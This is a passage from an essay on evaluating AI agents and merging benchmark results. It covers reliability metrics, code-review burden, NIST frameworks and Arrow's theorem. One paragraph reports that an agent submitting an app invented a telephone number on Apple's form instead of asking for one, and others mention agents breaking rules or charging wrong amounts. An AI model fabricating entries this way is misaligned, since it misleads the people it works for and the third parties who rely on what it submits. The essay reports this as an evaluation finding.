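Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. They borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and divided an agent's reliability into four parts with twelve measures in total.

| Part | What the evaluator does | What the small firm could learn |
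|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Runs each task five times and compares the outcomes, actions and resources used | Whether a repair that worked today would work tomorrow |
| Robustness | Rewords instructions, changes data formats and makes tools fail, then compares accuracy with the normal run | Whether the model copes when a colleague phrases the request differently |
| Predictability | Asks the agent how confident it is after each task and checks this against the result | Which repairs a person should look at |
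| Safety | Uses a language model to search the logs for broken rules and rate their severity | How much damage a failure might do |

Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes by averaging the earlier formula, (2*p* − 1)², over all tasks. In the repair example, X solves 40 of the 100 repairs on every attempt and 10 on none, and each of these 50 repairs scores 1. The other 50 each score 0.04 or 0.36, depending on how the five attempts split, so X's consistency is between 0.52 and 0.68.

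Y and Z both have a range of 0.81 to 0.87. Z matches Y's range partly because it fails 30 repairs every time, compared with 20 for Y. The firm would still prefer Y, which solves 60 repairs on every attempt, compared with 50 for Z.

Predictability also takes more than one number to measure. An agent is well *calibrated* if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It has good *discrimination* if it is more confident about its successes than its failures. Suppose two agents each complete 80 out of 100 repairs. The first states 80% confidence every time, so its calibration is perfect, but the firm can't tell which 20 repairs to check. The second states 95% for every success and 30% for every failure. Its calibration score is lower, at 0.90, but the firm could accept the repairs with 95% confidence and have someone check only the other 20.

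The Brier score combines the two properties. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The first agent scores 0.84 and the second 0.98. These scores match the agents' value to the firm better than calibration alone does.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but keep safety separate. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have a good average score. For the small firm, one deleted customer database could matter more than months of successful repairs.

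### Whether reliability rose with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, where an agent answers questions by searching the web and working with files, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Accuracy rose steadily from older models to newer ones on both benchmarks. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

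Newer models were better calibrated, and on the airline tasks they broke fewer rules but still charged or refunded wrong amounts. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models may vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

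The agents also handled broken tools better than reworded requests. Most recovered when a tool returned an error, but several lost accuracy on GAIA when the same question was reworded. This is a problem for a firm whose staff phrase requests in different ways.

Princeton University's comment to NIST reports results from an earlier round, which covered 14 models released up to late 2025 and more than 500 benchmark runs. In that round, too, accuracy had clearly improved while overall reliability had barely changed. The same group ran both rounds and many of the models overlap, so the later round is not independent confirmation. It does show that the models of early and mid-2026 had not closed the gap.

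One objection is that reliability will follow from accuracy, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Small failure rates also add up when agents work unattended. If the firm hands over ten repairs a night and each has a 90% chance of success, all ten will succeed on only about 35% of nights. At 99% per repair, the figure is about 90%.

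METR's 80% time horizon requires a higher success rate than its 50% horizon, but even 80% would be low for this firm. A firm with a reviewer could tolerate a much higher failure rate. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to say whether a claim refers to supervised or unattended use.

Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a general claim about reliability. Each used only one scaffold, and a better one might make the same model more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also turned off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it, so agents may vary more in normal use than in these tests. The tests measure qualities that users care about, but in a laboratory and on tasks that users didn't choose.

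### From code written to code reviewed

Software companies keep detailed records of their work, so researchers can track code after a model helps write it. A developer proposes a change in a *pull request*, colleagues or automated tools review it, and someone merges it into the shared code. The company may later release a new version, which customers may download. Researchers can measure something different at each stage.

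In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. They had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Merged requests per engineer, the company's own measure, increased by a factor of 2.31.

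Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. He et al. estimated the part due to AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they began using the tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The gain was only about 12% when a developer started, then grew with use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

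He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this invites people to split their work into smaller pieces. The problem appeared in review. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews spread to 84%.

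A count of merged requests doesn't capture any of this. The company hit its target in the tenth month while people were reading a smaller share of its code. The share of work that reversed earlier changes did not grow, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weak evidence about slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair two years later.

Studies of code review elsewhere have produced different results, which makes it risky to rely on a single measure. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, got no review. The reviews they did get came largely from other AI agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds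 with AI-generated code than with human code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but the AI-labelled requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, a delay that counting rounds would miss.

He and colleagues followed the code only through merging and any early fixes or reversals, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show the value of the added code. Releases and downloads would come closer to showing it. Downloads would be a poor measure of a model's skill, because people may not want more software however good the model is. But a company that hoped AI would bring in more customers would need to count downloads.

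The firm in the repair example has a more modest aim, and the cost of checking matters more to it. Suppose it hires a reviewer after all, whose time costs $10 per attempt. A working repair then costs between about $18 and $22 with Z, between $17.50 and $28 with X, and between about $21 and $25 with Y. Without the reviewer, Z was the cheapest whatever the exact success rates were, but now the firm would need to know those rates to tell which is cheapest.

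### One real task, watched closely

Company records show what happened but often not why. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues propose a different kind of evidence in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). In an open-world evaluation, an agent works on one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting with live services. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study the logs instead of relying on a score.

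For their first case, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They cared more about the paperwork than the programming. The agent had to set up certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and wait for a decision. It had its own virtual computer and accounts, and the researchers told it that it was being evaluated.

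The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but four of those were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was needed because the agent lost track of login details it already had.

Success or failure alone would have hidden most of what the researchers learned:

- When Apple's form asked for a telephone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one.
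- The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest paid for checking whether Apple had replied.
- Partway through the wait, the agent reorganised how it did these checks, and the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.
- The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store picture had visible formatting errors.

A software firm could use each of these findings. The invented number is a reason to check what an agent enters on forms, and the bill is evidence that waiting can cost more than working. Apple's approval is a rough measure of quality, since its reviewers let the broken switch through.

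The method is a much weaker guide to how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues ran the full task once, so an agent that succeeds only one time in twenty could have produced the same result by luck. They accept that such evaluations can't rank models cleanly, that other researchers will have trouble repeating them, and that human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did itself. Apple also raised no serious objection to the app, so the run didn't show how the agent would handle a rejection.

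Kapoor and colleagues also have a different purpose from the small firm. They want early warning of what agents can do under favourable conditions, which is useful to an app store that may soon receive many automated submissions. A best-case result isn't typical just because the setting is realistic. The firm would need to see the same kind of task repeated many times to judge dependability, and it couldn't afford that for long at $1,000 a run.

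### Assessments that organisations design themselves

The firm could instead use its own past work to test the model. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework is meant for this sort of testing. It covers systems from simple statistical models to agents and is designed to assess their real-world impact and outcomes.

The firm's objective would be unattended repairs that still work in the morning, and the main concept would be dependability. One of the assessment's "Events" might be to give Y bugs that the firm's staff have already fixed, limited to the kinds that Y fixed every time in the original test. The firm's software tests could check the results, and a log could record the cost and any files the agent shouldn't have touched. Someone would also record how long they spent cleaning up.

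The firm can work out how many old bugs it needs. If Y failed on 5% of such repairs, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be just under 5%. So if Y completes 59 different repairs without a failure, the firm has fairly good grounds to think the true failure rate is below 5%. At $6 an attempt, this costs $354. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 successful repairs in a row and cost $1,794. Many small firms won't have 299 suitable bugs on file, and the calculation assumes that next year's bugs will resemble last year's.

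This seems a better use of a few hundred dollars than a closer reading of public scores. It still requires someone with the time and skill to set up the test and judge the output. The worked example and practical guidance in NIST's draft should help, but in August 2026 NIST was still asking whether the framework suited different systems and settings. A trade association that wrote one assessment for many similar firms might get more from it than each firm would alone.

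### Slow, local and soon out of date

The main objection to evidence from real use is that it arrives too late. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to reach the target. The paper came out in July 2026, but the newest model released during the study dates from February of that year. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. When they tested a made-up release date in a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

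The results are also specific to one company. It encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending, so He and colleagues regard their estimate as closer to an upper bound than an average. Within the company, starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code collections begun since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been chance. A firm with old software would therefore be unwise to plan on the company's average.

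Part of the reply is that some of these findings concern people more than models. If a new model triples the amount of code and the number of reviewers grows by half, each reviewer will have twice as much to read, whichever company made the model. A better model might produce code that needs less checking. The firm could find out from its own reviewers' experience, but a higher benchmark score wouldn't settle the question.

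A one-month trial would have measured the initial gain of 12% but missed most of what followed. Similarly, a trial that ended before reviewers fell behind would have understated the work the tools created for them. Randomised trials of human uplift face the same problem if they give people too little time to learn.

Local tests can also be quick. Once the firm has its 59 old bugs and a way to check the results, it can test a new model on them the day it comes out. The bugs are also a fairer test than public questions, as long as they aren't in a developer's training data. The firm can't repeat a year of everyday use as quickly, so it would have to carry over last year's figures for clean-up time and staff habits, and correct them as new records come in.

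Users still have to make a first decision before they have any results of their own. A sensible firm would use public scores to drop the models that are clearly too weak or too expensive, as many of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees did, then spend its own money on testing the two or three that remain. For each of these, it would have a benchmark score, a consistency figure, a bill and a reviewer's complaints, with no obvious rule for combining them.

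## Whether different observers' results should be merged

The small firm can decide its own trade-offs because it pays for both the repairs and the failures. An evaluator who also publishes for the regulator and the developer has a harder choice between reporting all three measures and combining them into one score per model.

Merging results into a single score lets a buyer compare twenty models in a minute, while few people would read twenty reports. It also makes it harder for a company to quote only its best results. If several tests rank models in much the same order, as Desai and colleagues found for many capability benchmarks, their average depends less on the faults of any one test.

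The case for keeping results separate is strongest when a system does well on one measure and badly on another, because an average lets the good result make up for the bad one. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) questions whether it should. The firm has nobody checking repairs overnight, so a low price is of little use if the repairs don't work. The paper also points out that adding up different criteria requires a common scale. To add repairs to dollars, an evaluator has to decide how many dollars a repair is worth, and readers of the total won't see that decision unless the evaluator publishes it.

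### Merging the repair results

The simplest way to merge the three measures is to give each one a vote.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs solved at least once | X (90) | Y (80) | Z (70) |
| Repairs solved all five times | Y (60) | Z (50) | X (40) |
| Cost per attempt | Z ($2) | X ($4) | Y ($6) |

Model X beats Y on two of the three measures, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Majority voting therefore ranks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, so a buyer who switched whenever another model did better on most measures would keep switching indefinitely.

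Giving one measure extra votes doesn't help much. If the measure "repairs solved at least once" gets two votes, X still beats Y and Y still beats Z, but X and Z tie, which is no more consistent. If it gets three, it outvotes the other two measures combined, and the merged ranking is identical to that measure's ranking.

Averaging depends on how far apart the models score as well as how they rank. Suppose the evaluator rescales each measure so that the best of the three models gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

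| Model | Solved at least once | Solved all five times | Cost | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

With equal weights all three models score 0.5, so the weights alone pick the winner. Call them *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, in the order of the columns, and let them add up to 1. X scores *w*₁ + *w*₃/2, Y scores *w*₁/2 + *w*₂, and Z scores *w*₂/2 + *w*₃. It follows that

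- X beats Y when *w*₂ is below one third,
- Y beats Z when *w*₃ is below one third, and
- Z beats X when *w*₁ is below one third.

Small changes to the weights can change the winner. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, X wins. Y wins if the 0.4 is moved to repairs solved every time, and Z wins if it is moved to cost. Few readers would find any of these weightings suspicious.

The scores also depend on which other models are in the table. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, X leads Y by 0.55 to 0.50. Suppose the table also included a model W that solves 70 repairs at least once and 40 every time, at $10 an attempt. W is no better than X, Y or Z on any measure, but including it widens the cost scale, which now runs from $2 to $10. X's rescaled cost result rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and Y's from 0 to 0.5. Y then leads X by 0.65 to 0.625, although neither model has changed.

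The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, such as 0 to 100 repairs and $0 to some maximum cost. But the choice of maximum cost then affects the ranking as a weight would. With equal weights, a maximum of $10 puts Z first, $20 produces another three-way tie, and $40 puts Y first.

### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings has some such defect, and Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) apply his theorem to benchmarks in *Beyond Arrow*. Suppose there are at least three models and two measures, and the rule uses only the order in which each measure ranks the models. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

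- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of orders.
- If one model is ahead of another on every measure, it is ahead in the merged ranking.
- No single measure always decides the result.
- The merged order of two models depends only on how the measures order those two, whatever other models are in the table.

Majority voting fails the first condition, as the repair example shows. Giving one measure three of the five votes fails the third. Ranking models by their average position fails the last, because adding a new model can change the positions of existing ones.

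The theorem doesn't apply to averages of raw scores, because they use more than the order of the systems. Rofin and colleagues built up leaderboards one system at a time and counted how often adding a system changed the order of those already there. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, this never happened under the plain average, but it happened about eight times per run under the Borda count, which awards points for each position. This stability is an advantage of averaging, but it comes from assuming that a point on one task is worth a point on another. The human baseline on GLUE ranked up to 13 places higher under other rules than under the average.

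How serious a problem the theorem is for an evaluator depends on what the measures represent. Arrow was writing about people, who, unlike measures, have a claim to be heard. A hospital could reasonably rank AI systems by patient safety and use cost only to break ties, even though this breaks the third condition. But if each column represents an audience, ranking by one column means ignoring what the other audiences need.

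### Cycles and reversals on HELM

Gordienko and colleagues looked for both failures in data from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a framework that records several metrics for each model. They used its results for 23 models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

The formal logic results formed the same kind of cycle as in the repair example, with each model beating one of the others on two of the three metrics. GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers.

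In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one set of three models formed a cycle on some three of the six metrics searched. But when Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on every subject, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with the 66.6% expected from random rankings.

To test stability, they ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average position on accuracy, time and answer length, then added one more model. This changed the order of some of the original models in 44 of the 57 subjects. In high school world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it moved only Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed. HELM ranks models by the average share of comparisons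 they win, which produces the same order as averaging positions and so has the same weakness.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the percentages could be quite different for current models. The arithmetic behind a flip doesn't depend on the models' age, though, and buyers still have to weigh quality against cost.

### When merging behaves well

Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics may produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues tested for three patterns that guarantee a consistent result from majority voting. Two of the patterns guarantee this only when the number of metrics is odd.

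Rankings are *single-peaked* if you can arrange the models in a line so that, on every measure, results get steadily worse on either side of the best model. With three models, this means one of them is never last. The repair results aren't single-peaked because each model is last on one measure. If Y cost $3 an attempt instead of $6, the order on cost would be Z, Y, X, and Y would never be last. Each measure would still have a different winner, but majority voting would put Y first, Z second and X third.

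Rankings are *group-separable* if every set of three or more models contains a group that each measure ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest. A few models that are both less accurate and slower than all the others would form such a group. The strictest pattern is near-agreement, where any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The table shows how often each pattern held in all 57 subjects at once.

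| Pattern | All 3,486 combinations | Accuracy metrics only | With time or length included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Near-agreement | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

Merging was safest for the accuracy metrics, which needed it least because they differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting the grader tolerates. Combining one accuracy metric with both time and length is closer to the repair example. Majority voting still gave a consistent ranking for 80.8% of those cases, since it can work even when none of the patterns holds. Larger comparisons gave consistent rankings less often. With nine models, the figure was 80% for three metrics and 58% for four.

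Gordienko and colleagues cite Zhang and Hardt (2024), who used Arrow's theorem to study a trade-off between diversity and stability in benchmarks with many tasks. If all the tasks rank the models alike, the overall ranking is stable, but each extra task adds little information. Tasks that rank the models differently add more information, but they also make the overall ranking more likely to change when a new model is added. The HELM results fit this account, because all three patterns were more common when the metrics agreed and less common when the metrics included time or length.

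Choosing one best model is easier than ranking them all. Gordienko and colleagues compared models on accuracy, time and length in 4,731 cases. Majority voting ranked all the models consistently in 3,825 cases, and one model beat every other head to head in 3,965. The gap was wider on OpenML, where they compared older machine-learning methods on 80 datasets. Voting gave a complete ranking on 40 of those datasets and a clear winner on 61.

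The winner was also more robust than the full ranking. In 85.5% of the HELM cases that had a complete ranking, the winner stayed the same under any change of up to 10% in the models' running times. The full ranking stayed the same in only 67.3% of those cases.

If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. In the repair example, the shortlist is X, Y and Z, which rules out W but does not help anyone choose among them.

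### An index whose parts change

The company Artificial Analysis merges the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index, which it revised twice in early September 2026. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated test of scientific reasoning, and added tests on office-style work and long documents. It also gave more weight to tests whose questions it keeps private. Version 4.3 followed within days, with a new edition of Terminal-Bench and a test of workflow automation. GPT-6 Astra scores 53 on that version.

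Each revision had a good reason, but a score of 53 on version 4.3 doesn't mean the same as 53 on version 4.1. Suppose an index averages ten tests, and a model scores 95 on a saturated one and 50 on each of the others, for an index score of 54.5. If the publisher replaces the saturated test with a new one on which the model scores 40, the index falls to 49. A chart that joined the two versions would show a decline even though the model had not changed.

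Readers can't always correct for this by adding a constant. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models' time horizons on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between the versions was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, if one model's horizon is twice another's on version 1.0, it would be about 2.3 times the other's on version 1.1. The slope is uncertain with only seven models, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a constant shift would take about 31. A publisher that revises an index should therefore run many models on both versions and publish both scores.

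The index also leaves out price. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task, according to figures that Artificial Analysis also publishes. A buyer who saw only the scores would miss this large saving. The company also offers separate indices for capabilities such as using tools and handling long documents, and a reader with a particular job in mind would do better to start with those.

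### Connecting levels without a total

A level of abstraction is a set of observables chosen for a purpose. Floridi and Sanders use several levels together in a *gradient of abstraction*, a finite set of levels with stated relations between them. The relations have to be consistent, so that a limit on what can happen at one level still holds after translation to another.

In a *nested* gradient, each level adds detail to the one above it. Every finer observation matches exactly one coarser observation, and every coarser one has at least one finer match. For example, each wavelength an engineer measures from a traffic light corresponds to red, amber or green. In the repair example, the finer level could record how many of the five attempts succeeded, and the coarser level could group those counts into three values.

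| Successes in five attempts | Coarser value | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 to 4 | Sometimes | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | Always | 40 | 60 | 50 |

The regulator adds the last two rows together, while the firm reads only the last. Neither needs a weight, and their results cannot contradict each other. If the firm later hires a reviewer, it can use the finer level to find which of the "sometimes" repairs succeeded four times out of five.

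In a *disjoint* gradient, the levels have no observables in common and nothing translates from one to another, as with success and cost in the repair example. In Floridi and Sanders's chess example, one spectator sees only columns. If a second spectator saw only rows, their two records together would be enough to recover the game. Averaging column and row numbers would lose it again, because a piece in column 3 and row 5 has the same average, 4, as a piece in column 4 and row 4.

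The two chess records are useful together only if a reader can match them move by move. Similarly, an evaluator who publishes success and cost separately should label both with the attempt number. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether X's failures cost more than its successes.

Floridi and Sanders show that a nested gradient can be turned into a disjoint one, and vice versa. For example, a gradient is nested if its first level records success and its second records success and cost. Removing success from the second level makes the gradient disjoint. The choice between them is therefore mostly a matter of presentation.

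Their method allows a merged score. A weighted average counts as a coarser level because each set of results gives exactly one average. The publisher would only have to state the formula, which would reveal the weights, and keep the detailed results available. The method doesn't help a buyer who has read the results at every level and still can't decide.

### Measurement trees and the ARIA pilot

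Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) at NIST propose something similar in *Branching Out*, but with a single figure at the top. In a *measurement tree*, the raw data are at the bottom, and each point above summarises the points directly below it. The evaluator chooses the rule for each summary. If the data are 1 and 3 in one group and 2 and 2 in another, taking the mean at every step gives 2 at the top, while taking the maximum gives 3. A reader who doubts the top figure can trace it back to the data.

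Greenberg and colleagues also define when one tree ranks above another. Both must have the same shape and the same rules, and the higher one must be at least as good at every point. Otherwise the pair is unranked, which is why mathematicians call this a *partial order*.

If the three totals in the repair example are the data, X, Y and Z are unranked relative to each other, because each is best on one total. All three rank above W, and no choice of positive weights could reverse that. This result is useful because it rules out W, which nobody should buy, and leaves the trade-offs among the other three to the reader. The method works less well with finer data. If the 500 separate attempts are the data, a single success by W on an attempt that X failed leaves the two unranked.

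NIST (2025) reported in November on the first large trial of these trees, the pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). The pilot covered chatbots for three tasks: planning travel, discussing television series without spoilers, and planning meals. Each chatbot was tested with scripted prompts, attacks by people trying to make it break its rules, and ordinary use by volunteers. Expert annotators judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. The table shows results for one chatbot per task, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk.

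| Kind of testing | Who judged | Travel | Television | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | Annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Attacks | Annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Attacks | Testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Ordinary use | Annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary use | Testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The overall figure averages the annotators and testers within each kind of testing, then takes the highest of the three results. For the meal planner, that is the 6.30 from scripted prompts. There were only eight of these prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. In normal use, people gave the meal planner 2.03. Taking the mean of the three results would have given an overall score of 4.16, and taking the median would have given 3.39. Readers can see this difference because the tree keeps the separate results,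 but someone who saw only 6.30 might think the volunteers had a bad experience.

Averaging the testers' and annotators' scores also hides how the gap between them varied by chatbot. In ordinary use, the testers scored the television chatbot worse than the annotators did, but scored the other two better. The two groups were answering different questions. Annotators looked for problems such as broken rules and outdated or superfluous information, while testers rated how helpful, complete and satisfying the answers were. A satisfying answer can still break a rule, so the gap between the scores isn't necessarily a disagreement. NIST plans to align the two sets of questions in future rounds, which would make real disagreements easier to identify.

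Readers can't use the pilot to rank the chatbots. NIST warns that the columns aren't comparable, because each covers a different chatbot and a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. The pilot shows that evaluators can combine different kinds of evidence and keep it traceable, but it doesn't show that the combined score predicts how risky a chatbot is.

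### A portfolio of measures

After reviewing 56 sources, Costa lists 16 kinds of measurement that people could use to follow AI progress, including training resources, reliability, long tasks by agents, safety, human preferences and results in the field. He argues against averaging them into one "AGI score" and proposes a portfolio in which each measure keeps its own role and uncertainty.

His main reason is that the measures have different weaknesses. Preference votes cover a long period, but their results change with the voting procedure. Field results reflect real work but are hard to attribute to one model. Training compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in his sample of 62. A safety result can matter a great deal to a decision without rising or falling with general capability. An average of all these measures would have no clear meaning, and nobody could estimate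 its uncertainty.

A portfolio can also show when several results come from the same observer. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. An index that counted each result as separate evidence would give most of the weight to one set of tasks and methods.

The small firm is unlikely to study a list of 16 measures, and a long list gives companies more results to pick from when they advertise. A publisher can limit both problems by fixing a short list in advance and printing every result for every model. Costa wrote his preprint alone and scored the maturity of the 16 kinds of measurement by his own judgement. He didn't test whether people make better decisions with a portfolio than with an index.

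### Decisions that need a single ranking

Many decisions don't require merging results. A regulator can demand a safeguard whenever a model crosses a limit on one measure, regardless of how other models perform. The firm can set a standard for each measure, such as at least 50 repairs solved every time and a cost of no more than $5 an attempt. Only Z meets both, so the firm doesn't have to decide how many repairs a dollar is worth.

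More than one candidate may meet the standards, though, and some decisions allow only one. If the firm accepts $6 an attempt, both Y and Z qualify, but it can afford only one subscription. A developer with two versions of a model may have to choose which to release. A regulator with a small staff has to rank models to decide which to examine first.

In such cases the decision can often supply the common unit. Suppose the firm gives each model only the kinds of repair it solved five times out of five, and each working repair saves *v* dollars of a programmer's time. If the models keep solving those repairs, one round is worth 60(*v* − 6) with Y, 50(*v* − 2) with Z and 40(*v* − 4) with X. Y is the best choice if a repair saves more than $26, Z is the best if it saves less, and X is never the best. This is a merged figure, but it is in dollars, and the firm can check *v* against its payroll.

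The regulator could not use that formula, because it does not account for attacks against somebody else. A merged score may suit one audience's decision, but that is no reason to give the same score to the others. They can merge the published results in their own way or leave them separate.

The hardest case is a single purchase for people with different needs, such as a government department that must buy one model for its security staff, programmers and accountants. Somebody has to set the weights by judgment, but the groups may not have to agree on exact numbers. On the rescaled scores for X, Y and Z, X has the highest combined score whenever repairs solved at least once carry more than a third of the weight and repairs solved every time carry less than a third. If everyone's preferred weights fall within that range, the department can buy X.

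## How a choice of measures is justified

A department can buy the wrong model even if its staff agree on the weights. Model X ranks first within their agreed range of weights because it solved 90 repairs at least once, but that count may be a poor guide to security work. Someone therefore has to show that each measure means what its readers think it means.

Evaluators can justify a choice of measures in four ways, which catch different mistakes. They can argue step by step from a concept to a test, state the assumptions behind a conclusion, check a measure against later events, or ask the people affected to help choose it.

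### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy and ideology. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI evaluators face the same problem, and adapts a four-level framework. The *background concept* is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, which specifies what to observe and how to combine the observations into a value. The *measurement instrument* is whatever produces the values, such as test questions, grader instructions and scoring rules. The *measurements* are the values themselves.

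Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators first choose the groups and the patterns of language to look for, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. They define the amount of demeaning text in an answer as the number of times these patterns occur. Once they have this definition, they decide who will do the counting, which could be linguists, members of the groups or paid online workers.

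The small firm wants to claim that Y can do routine repairs overnight with nobody checking. Its claim passes through the same levels.

| Level | The firm's claim about Y |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Dependability, which could mean working every time, harming nothing else, leaving readable code or stopping when stuck |
| Systematised concept | A repair is dependable if all five attempts fix the fault and break nothing else; the value is the number of such repairs |
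| Measurement instrument | 100 repairs, the projects' software tests and a rule for counting |
| Measurement | 60 |

Setting out the levels exposes a gap between the definition and the instrument. Under the definition, a repair must break nothing else, but the instrument records only whether each attempt passed the tests. If Y fixes a billing error but damages the address book, the attempt still passes unless a test covers the address book. The firm can add a check for other damage, or it can drop that requirement from the definition and make a weaker claim.

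Wallach and colleagues call this stage interrogation and recommend seven kinds of evidence. Two are the convergent and discriminant validity that Desai and colleagues tested on benchmarks. The firm could look for the other five as follows:

- Face validity is whether the definition and the test look reasonable. A programmer could read a dozen of the repairs and say whether they resemble the firm's work, which is quick but subjective.
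- Content validity is whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept and the instrument covers the definition. The missing check for damage is a failure of content validity.
- Hypothesis validity is whether the results fit what people already know. If Y were more consistent on tangled faults than on one-line typing errors, the firm should suspect the test.
- Predictive validity is whether the results forecast something outside the test, such as customer complaints.
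- Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring. If developers compete over repairs solved five times out of five, they may train models to make whatever small change passes the tests, and the code may become harder to maintain.

Separating the definition from the instrument also lets more people take part. A customer who has never seen a test harness can still object that "dependable" ought to include not losing data. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often skip the definition. They cite two stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Neither had a precise definition of a stereotype, so the online workers who helped make them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

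The framework doesn't specify how much evidence the firm needs. Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive answer to what counts as sufficiently valid, but that the standard should be higher when the stakes are high.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

One way to decide how much evidence is enough is to match it to the claim, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) require in *Measurement to Meaning*. They object to grand claims, such as that a model has general reasoning ability, when the support is a score on exam questions. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide to their paper for policymakers, gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That result alone doesn't show that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, who also needs common sense, adaptability and other abilities that the problems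 don't test.

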